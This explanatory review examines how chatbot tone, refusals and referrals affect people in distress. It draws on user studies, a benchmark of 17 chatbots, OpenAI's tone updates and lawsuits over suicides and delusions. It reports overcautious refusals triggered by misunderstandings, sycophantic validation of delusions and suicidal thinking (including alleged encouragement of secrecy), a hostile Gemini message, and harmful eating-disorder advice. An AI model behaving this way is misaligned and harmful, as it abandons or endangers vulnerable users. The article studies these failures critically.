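Tang, Qian and colleagues studied refusals in more detail in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They defined refusals broadly, including gentle changes of subject.

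Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support, so the researchers also asked users and professionals to rate written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. The two groups together averaged 3.49 for the first minutes or hours after a refusal and 4.07 for the following days, weeks or months. They apparently expected a refusal to be slightly harmful at first and to have almost no effect later.

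Ratings varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation among users was 1.92, so many must have rated refusals as clearly harmful or clearly helpful. With so few people, chance could easily explain the gap between users and professionals. The long-term ratings are also guesses about what would happen to someone else, because the researchers didn't follow anyone over time.

The scenarios probably made refusals look worse than they usually are, because people rarely post about refusals that went well. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites, got 2,791 results and found only 18 usable accounts, most of them negative.

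### The five stages of a refusal

The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Tang and colleagues use the interviews to divide a refusal into five stages: the user's expectations, the trigger, the wording, the referral, and what the user does afterwards.

People form expectations of a chatbot long before anything goes wrong. One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend because of newspaper articles and people he knew. When it refused to discuss something, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits early on. One professional tells all her patients at the outset that she will have to act if she fears they are about to kill themselves, so that they won't feel betrayed if she does.

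Misunderstandings often trigger refusals. Another man remarked that alcohol made him more tired now that he was older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman asked about the ritual use of a prayer, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. In both cases, a question such as "Do you mean…?" would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

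The wording of a refusal can make a user feel at fault. One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot told her that she had brought up something inappropriate. She still came to prefer flat refusals to soft ones, because the soft ones were buried in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she had to work out what was going on. Some directness therefore helps, as long as the chatbot is direct about its own limits and doesn't blame the user.

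The same woman liked a line from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it attributed the limitation to the system. But if the company has barred the topic, the line is untrue. "I'm not able to discuss this, but you haven't done anything wrong by bringing it up" would be just as kind and more honest.

People's reactions to referrals depended on what help they could reach. The man who told ChatGPT about alcohol felt "infantilized" by the advice to see a doctor, since he already knew that doctors existed. A disabled woman was upset by suggestions to take a walk outside, and she worried that calling 988 could bring the police to her door. The professionals mostly supported referrals anyway, because they considered chatbots' own crisis support too unpredictable. But one of them said that being given only a phone number could feel as if the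 AI were hanging up. She suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, which gives them a choice and prompts them to think about making contact.

Some users later changed their minds. The man who had felt betrayed by a friend decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another man understood the reason for the refusal but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third person switched to Gemini. A therapist who has to break a patient's confidence can try to repair the relationship at the next session, but the professionals saw no equivalent in chatbots.

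Six users are too few to show how common any of these reactions are, but much of the hurt they described came from being misunderstood, blamed or abandoned. A chatbot could avoid all three and still decline the request.

### What people in distress want from safeguards

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Of these, 79% were satisfied with the conversation. More than half had never tried a helpline, and about a third had turned to the chatbot because they feared other people would judge them. A chatbot that only names a helpline is directing these users to something they may have been avoiding.

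The advice to "talk to someone you trust" can be just as unhelpful. One respondent's only support was her boyfriend, who was the person she was having problems with. A chatbot that asked what support she had before recommending anyone would have learned this.

The high satisfaction figure may not be representative, since the respondents had chosen to use a chatbot and to answer a survey about it. Only four described turning to a chatbot while actively suicidal, so the study is mostly about other kinds of crisis, such as fights with relatives and worsening depression.

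People with mental illness don't generally want developers to remove the safeguards. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed asked for clear guidelines and routes to human help, but opposed a ban on using chatbots for mental health. One woman with post-traumatic stress disorder said that when she told ChatGPT she was really low, it told her to call her doctor, which was "actually very helpful". The man in Tang's study found similar advice infantilising, but he had only mentioned feeling tired after a drink. Purohit and Heuer's interviews excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who might see safeguards differently.

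### When the user turns the referral down

Many people turn down a helpline, and until recently researchers had hardly tested how chatbots respond when they do. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

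Every conversation included a referral to outside help, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. The chatbots differed in whether they kept recommending help after the user rejected it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped once the user said no, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through all ten rejections. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first rejection in at least half of their conversations.

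Neither extreme resembles good crisis care. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. That question would have been useful to the woman who feared a visit from the police. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, another persistent model, did so in 90.7%. Repeated referrals are therefore a poor sign of how closely a chatbot monitors the danger.

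Chatbots can also stop making referrals without abandoning the user. While the user was declining help, the four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply. But chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. It replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and asked about safety. The reply was warm, but Claude accepted the role of sole confidant, which could encourage dependence.

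For all five chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in two versions, the newer version gave up on the referral sooner. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The researchers can't say why, and whether the change is good or bad depends on what replaces the referral. The user in the tests always declined in the same scripted words and gave no reasons, and the models were tested without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps.

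A chatbot could respect the user's answer and still ask about the obstacle by saying, "All right, we can keep talking. Are you safe at the moment? And what puts you off calling them?" Nobody has tested whether replies like this make people more likely to get help.

### Gentle words that presume too much

Scripted kindness can alienate people as much as a scripted refusal. OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model in March with *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The company conceded there that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be overbearing and sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". It promised fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." ChatGPT's formulaic lines had by then become memes, according to Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'*.

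"Stop. Take a breath." could help someone who has just written that they can't breathe for panic. Sent to someone who has asked a calm question, it implies that they are hysterical and gives them an order. The wording is equally gentle in both cases, but only the first user has shown any sign of agitation.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by telling them that they're "not broken". The user hadn't said that they felt broken, so the reassurance may put the idea into their head. The same words would have addressed a real concern if the user had written "I feel broken".

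The fault, then, was unwarranted certainty about the user's state. GPT-5.2 Instant was already warm, and making it warmer or colder wouldn't have helped, since "Oh, you poor thing, take a breath" and "You're panicking" both assume that the user is distressed. OpenAI also said the update would reduce "overly declarative phrasing", which fits this explanation.

The old reply also sounds false in a second way. A heading near the end introduces a "brutally honest" question, but the question is whether the user is surrounded by people who aren't suited to the kind of love they want. This is a flattering guess labeled as blunt, and a user who had asked for honesty might mistake it for an honest assessment.

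GPT-5.3 Instant's reply opens with the claim that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, usually not because anything is wrong with them. This is still reassuring, but a model can have better grounds for a claim about people in general than for one about the user. The reply later includes statements about what the user wants from a relationship and describes dating there as harder for "high-quality people". It also mentions the user's coming move to New York, so the model may have drawn on earlier conversations. Even so, the example OpenAI chose to demonstrate the new tone still contains some presumption and flattery.

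Similar reassurance appears in the reply about aircraft stealing thoughts, which OpenAI had published as a model answer about four months earlier. It tells the user that feeling targeted doesn't mean they are "crazy" and that they are "not in trouble", although they had mentioned neither fear. Assuming these fears is more reasonable there, because someone in that state may well have both. But it is safer to ask what feels most frightening, as the reply does at the end.

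OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant would also refuse fewer harmless questions and moralise less before answering. It published figures for the fall in factual errors, but none for refusals or tone.

### How ChatGPT's default tone has moved

Since early 2025 OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted ChatGPT's tone, often in response to complaints about the previous adjustment. The first big correction was the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update that had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described that update as "overly flattering or agreeable". It had reached everyone by Friday 25 April 2025. Late that Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

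Some of OpenAI's expert testers were worried about the change in the model's tone and style before the release, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Testers who focus on tone can miss what a model is agreeing to. OpenAI's release checks also had no test for sycophancy. The company later added such tests and promised that personality problems could block a release even when the measured scores looked good.

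When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, many users made the opposite complaint, that it was cold. Can (2026) reports in *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak* that OpenAI responded by having the model give small compliments. These complaints don't show whether GPT-5 was less kind or only less agreeable, because people tend to perceive disagreement as cold. If users missed being understood, compliments on their questions seem unlikely to have helped.

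OpenAI then began to vary the model according to the subject, a plan it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Later that September, after strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that ChatGPT might switch to another model for a single message when a conversation became emotional, and would say which model was active if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A more careful model may well give a better answer, but a user who doesn't know about the switch may notice only that the voice changed when they mentioned something painful. One woman in Tang and colleagues' interviews described a "safety model" suddenly appearing in this way.

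According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated the default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. The table shows the results OpenAI reported. An "undesired" reply is one that falls short of the company's own guidelines.

| Subject | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies to difficult test conversations, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, before and after |
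|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. Even so, the clinicians' results show a much smaller improvement than the automated ones. For psychosis and mania, the share of replies failing the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths, while the clinicians saw a drop of about two-fifths. A model can learn to pass an automated test without improving as much in psychiatrists' judgment.

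The guidelines can also conflict with what a particular user needs. In OpenAI's sample reply about emotional reliance, a user says they prefer talking to AI to talking to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give them, and that they deserve connection with others too. This is good advice for someone drifting away from their friends, but the disabled woman in Tang's study used ChatGPT to save her limited energy for the people she could see. Without it, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad". In the sample reply, ChatGPT does ask what makes these conversations easier than talking to people, but only after giving the advice.

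In May 2026 ChatGPT's default model changed again, to GPT-5.5 Instant. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised more concise answers and a more natural tone. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports that the company wanted the model to be more direct without losing its warmth. The model also uses more of what people have told it before, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) points out that this could increase their reliance on it.

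The same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when relevant. The company reports a 39% improvement in safe replies to difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm in which the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

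If the notes work, ChatGPT could be careful with the few people who need it and stop treating everyone else as fragile. But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 4.93 for relevance. A mistaken note could carry a wrong assumption about someone's state of mind into the next conversation, and the user wouldn't know why the chatbot had become so cautious.

### When a familiar companion changes

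A change of tone can hurt users even when the new tone would have been acceptable from the start. In February 2023 Luka blocked erotic role-play in its app Replika. Users who regarded their Replika as a partner reported that it had turned cold overnight and answered affection with scripted deflections. Some described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide-prevention resources. The next month Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

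Similarly, Quartz (2026) reports that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users started petitions to bring it back, and some called it their best friend. OpenAI still retired the model in February 2026.

Posts and petitions can't show how many people suffered or for how long, because people who weren't bothered by the change had little reason to write. The distress also doesn't show that warm chatbot companions are good for people, since someone can grieve for a relationship that was limiting their life.

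These cases are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people came to like cool chatbots better over four weeks, because those participants had a cool chatbot from the first day and lost nothing. Replika's users had paid for a companion, confided in it and built habits around it before the company changed the companion's behaviour without their agreement. A developer who wants a less intimate default could start with new users, and give existing ones notice, an honest explanation and time to adjust.

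### What the developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Neither asks for a choice between honesty and kindness.

OpenAI's Model Spec asks the model to be kind and honest, which rules out white lies. It discourages sycophancy and says the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question. When people want criticism of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board and not just praise it. In October 2025 OpenAI made it explicit that the model should also respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

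Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also rules out white lies. It says Claude should tell the truth diplomatically but never sacrifice the truth to diplomacy. Claude may choose what to emphasise and say it compassionately. It shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

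The constitution also treats excessive caution as a fault. It warns against needless caveats, unrequested moralising and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. Tang's participants made much the same complaints. Users can also ask for blunt or harsh feedback, and can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. That condition is difficult to judge because people don't always disclose that they are at risk. Someone who thinks very badly of themselves may ask for harsh feedback without showing any sign of risk.

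Written rules show what a company intends, but models don't always follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Test scores and effects on users

Most of what developers publish about tone concerns chatbots' replies rather than their effect on users' health. The October 2025 figures count replies that meet OpenAI's guidelines, and the May 2026 figures count safe replies in simulated high-risk conversations. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries.

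The main exception is OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT researchers, which measured effects on people. But it compared text chat with two spoken voices, so it can't show whether later changes to ChatGPT's written tone helped anyone.

In a published Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people sought support, advice or companionship from Claude, users' messages tended to become slightly more positive by the end. The analysis had no comparison group and didn't follow users afterwards, so it can't show whether they felt lasting relief or were just ending the conversation politely. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a randomised trial of how Claude's tone affects distressed users.

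Developers could learn more without spending much. Before a release, OpenAI already gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. With users' consent, it could also ask both groups a few weeks later how they were sleeping, whether they had seen friends, and whether they had sought help if they needed it.

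## What the incidents show about tone

Lawsuits, news reports and doctors' notes describe what happened to particular people, which developers' counts of good and bad replies do not. Much of this record is one-sided, because a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains what the person suing hopes to prove, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), an app maker's summary of court records.

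### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on the companion app Character.AI and had grown attached to a character modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October.

The character spoke to him as a lover, which goes far beyond ordinary kindness, but it didn't simply agree with him. The *New York Times* reported that when he mentioned killing himself, the character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right then, and it urged him to. The character had opposed suicide when he mentioned it explicitly, but responded to the euphemism as if he meant it literally. Asking him directly what he meant might have revealed the danger, but would have required the character to break from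 the romantic role-play.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. As Moen explains, she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as an alleged lack of age checks, and not where they concerned the ideas or expressions within it. A chatbot's tone is hard to classify as one or the other. The parties agreed on a settlement in principle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs dropped the case for good on 15 October, so no court will decide the question of tone in this case. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. The company had just filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

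### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), written by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT validated whatever he expressed. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it replied, "That mindset makes sense in its own dark way." It told him that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. According to the complaint, it also gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note. When he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, it urged him not to.

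An exchange from December 2024 shows how closely a bad reply can resemble a good one. Raine wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him. ChatGPT first acknowledged how hard such feelings are to share and said there was no shame in them, much as a crisis counsellor might. This validated his emotion, but ChatGPT then presented the thought of suicide as a common way to cope, saying that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In the quoted reply, it did not ask whether he was thinking of acting on the thought.

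The lawyers also fault ChatGPT for responding with empathy and open-ended questions without ever referring him elsewhere. Empathy is associated with better outcomes on crisis lines, so it is a poor explanation for the harm by itself. The alleged encouragement of secrecy is much more damaging because it cut off help that he seems to have wanted.

Fortune (2025) reported that the family also claims OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The family's lawyer, quoted by Metz for Bloomberg, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

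Both sides could be describing the replies accurately, because a chatbot can give someone a phone number a hundred times and still encourage them between those referrals. The case is pending in San Francisco.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her parents learned that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. They chose not to sue, so her case isn't in the court record, but they shared nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations with NPR, which published *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

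Rottenberg also had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. Her conversations with ChatGPT did show that she was, and the chatbot recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that chatbots don't connect people at risk with someone trained to assess them.

Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she wrote that it had catered to Sophie's impulse to hide the worst. A chatbot can give sensible advice in a kind tone and still go along with a person's decision to tell nobody, which is a subtler kind of deference than agreeing that life is worthless. Reiley's explanation is plausible but hard to test, since many people hide suicidal thoughts without ever using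 a chatbot.

### The seven lawsuits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Their central claim is that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). Four of the seven people whose cases the lawsuits describe had died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The three survivors are Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary hospital treatment, debt and damaged reputations among the harms the survivors suffered.

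TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* describes several ways in which ChatGPT allegedly agreed with users. Irwin's lawyers say that its flattery reinforced his delusions and that he spent 63 days in hospital. Madden says that it encouraged her to leave her job and withdraw from her family as part of a spiritual awakening. Shamblin's parents say that, in the hours before his death, it affirmed his decision to die.

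The Brooks case is the most informative about certainty. According to a *New York Times* investigation, Brooks, a Canadian with no history of psychosis, spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a world-changing kind of mathematics. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time it assured him that it was. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him the chance that it was true was close to zero, and he soon stopped believing in it.

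Brooks had repeatedly asked for honesty, and a confident "yes" made him think he had received it. Gemini's answer was just as definite but much better supported. Gemini also hadn't spent weeks building on the idea, which may have mattered as much as its plain wording. Brooks was already looking for a second opinion, and someone with a firmer delusion might have dismissed the answer.

In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco combined 12 cases, including Raine's and the seven. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco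 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. None of the 33 cases appears to have reached a verdict.

### Later cases

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits followed in December. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier reported that when he asked for a clinical assessment, ChatGPT put his risk of delusion near zero. A chatbot has no basis for such an estimate, and the clinical wording could make it sound more authoritative than flattery would.

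Adams's estate is suing in state court over her killing, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to put the federal case on hold (Daily Journal, 2026). Adams was not the one using the chatbot, so a study that follows only users would miss the harm to her.

Other suits filed in 2026 allege different failures:

- A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide, as Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*.
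- A Florida pastor says that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the claim.
- A parent says that ChatGPT did too little to prevent their child's suicide, according to Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*.

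The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, fits the usual account of sycophancy less well. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The San Francisco Focal reports the family's claim that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas that he hadn't raised. If so, it was leading him and not just agreeing with him. The family alleges that it later romanticized ancient deaths, helped him schedule posts to appear after his death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

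Most earlier lawsuits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March, so a later model presumably generated those replies. If the allegations are true, withdrawing one unusually flattering model didn't solve the problem.

### Hostile replies and bad advice

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about problems older people face. Gemini suddenly told him he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He told CBS News the message had frightened him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, worried about what it could do to someone who was alone and already thinking of self-harm. Google called the reply nonsensical, said it broke the company's policies and promised to prevent similar ones.

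The message was hostile and worded with complete certainty, but it didn't challenge anything Reddy had said. It shows how frightening abuse from a chatbot can be, but it is weak evidence about whether plain disagreement does harm. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened users in February 2023, mostly in long conversations, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Neither episode led to a known death.

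Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave harmful advice in a pleasant tone. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked it for help, and it gave her advice on losing weight, including restricting calories. When the psychologist Alexis Conason tested it by writing that she hated her body and had gained weight, it discussed how to lose weight safely. The association took Tessa down within days.

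The same tips might have been harmless on a general health site, but here they supported a wish to be thinner, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. An earlier version of Tessa, which used only replies written in advance by experts, had reduced concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial of 700 women. The company that ran Tessa had since added generative AI, so the experts no longer controlled its content, though it kept the same name and friendly manner.

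### Sorting the cases

The table shows which qualities plaintiffs or relatives connect with harm, and which appear in published replies. "Agreement" includes going along with a plan or endorsing a belief. "Shown" means the quality is visible in replies that users published, not that it caused an injury.

| Case | Warmth | Agreement | Unwarranted certainty | Hostility | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
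| Setzer | Alleged | Alleged | – | – | Alleged |
| Raine | Alleged | Alleged | – | – | Alleged |
| Rottenberg | Alleged | Alleged | – | – | Alleged |
| Brooks | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – | – |
| Soelberg | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – | – |
| Habib | – | Alleged | – | – | Alleged |
| Gemini's message | – | – | Shown | Shown | – |
| Tessa | – | Shown | Shown | – | – |

Agreement appears in seven of the eight cases. Warmth appears in five, always with agreement, so the cases don't show the effect of warmth alone. The Tessa case suggests that going along with a user can be dangerous even without intimacy. The experiments on personal conflicts are consistent with this, since approval had the same effect whether the style was friendly or neutral.

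### Whether warm agreement really predominates

In most of the best-known cases, the chatbot was warm and agreeable, but this doesn't show that warm agreement is the most dangerous tone, because most popular chatbots are warm most of the time. If 95% of all conversations were warm, about 95% of the incidents would involve a warm chatbot even if tone made no difference. Moore and colleagues' chat logs have the same limitation.

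People also stay longer with chatbots they like. Suppose a million people use a warm chatbot for 20 hours each, another million use a cold one for an hour each, and the risk of serious harm is one in a million per hour for both. There would be about 20 cases among users of the warm chatbot and about one among users of the cold one. If people stayed longer because of the warmth, it would have made each user's total risk 20 times higher without raising the hourly risk, and the total matters more to the user.

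Long conversations also leave more evidence. Rottenberg's parents learned of her conversations only because a friend looked at her laptop. A person who asks for help, gets a curt reply and closes the window leaves perhaps two lines of text, which relatives would have little reason to connect with what happened next. Lawyers also have reason to pick cases with months of intimate messages, because these support the argument that a company designed its product to create attachment.

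Extreme hostility is easy to notice, though. A single message from Gemini made international news even though it led to no known injury. If chatbots often abused people in distress, more screenshots would probably have appeared. Milder harm is the most likely to be missing from the record, such as when someone feels dismissed and stops looking for help.

### What doctors have recorded

Doctors' notes avoid some of these problems, because doctors don't write them to win lawsuits or attract readers. Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients of psychiatric services in central Denmark for mentions of chatbots, and found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, and others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. They also found notes about patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand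 their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The Danish study found harm in about 7 of every 10,000 patients, and the Vanderbilt study of psychosis linked to chatbots found about 1.3. These rates can't show which patients are in more danger, because the Danish team counted many kinds of harm and the American team only one. Both are probably undercounts. The studies provide little evidence about tone because short notes rarely record how the chatbot spoke.

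In a single case report, Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could read the conversations, in which the chatbot told her "You're not crazy". This reassurance, which might comfort someone who feared for her sanity, also reinforced her delusion. She had been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed to her psychosis.

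In another report, a 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with a toxic substance after consulting ChatGPT, and developed psychosis from the poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it named the substance without a specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Failing to ask what an answer is for can lead to harm even without flattery or attachment.

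Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a paper by researchers in London that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, harmful advice and self-harm, and also to short-term reductions in loneliness. That paper draws on existing research, so it adds to the list of possible harms but doesn't show how often they occur.

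### Why nobody can calculate a rate of harm

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people were harmed, how many were exposed, and roughly how many would have come to the same harm anyway. The count of people harmed is incomplete, and there is no estimate of how many would have been harmed anyway.

The third matters most because chatbots have so many users. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users died at that rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. We can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether the true number is higher or lower. The rate among users may also differ from the world average because users differ from the world population in age and country, and because people in distress may be more likely to use chatbots. Lawsuits also wouldn't show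 any deaths that a chatbot prevented.

A better study would follow a defined group of users, with their consent, and record which version of a chatbot they had, how long they used it and how it responded to them. It would link these records to hospital admissions and deaths, and compare users who had different versions by chance. Developers hold the conversations and health services hold the records of outcomes, but no published study seems to have joined them on this scale. It would need very many people to detect a difference in deaths, so self-harm treated in hospital would be a more practical outcome to measure.

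A single case can still justify a change, even if we don't know how often such cases happen. If ChatGPT did urge a boy to hide his plans from a family that could have stopped him, OpenAI has enough reason to prevent it from happening again.

### What regulators drew from the cases

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. When operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

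None of these requirements addresses warmth, bluntness, certainty or agreement. A chatbot could satisfy them all while endorsing a user's delusion between reminders. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure won't show whether anyone reached help, and Raine's case illustrates that a high number may mean little.

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories came closer to addressing tone in a letter to 13 AI companies. They objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked the companies to test for them before release, admit independent auditors and notify users who had been exposed. They asked for limits on agreement, but not for limits on kindness or for blunter chatbots. They warned that sycophantic and delusional outputs might break existing laws, but the letter created no new rule.

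Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states could therefore win by proving that OpenAI misled the public, without any court deciding how a chatbot should speak to a person in distress.
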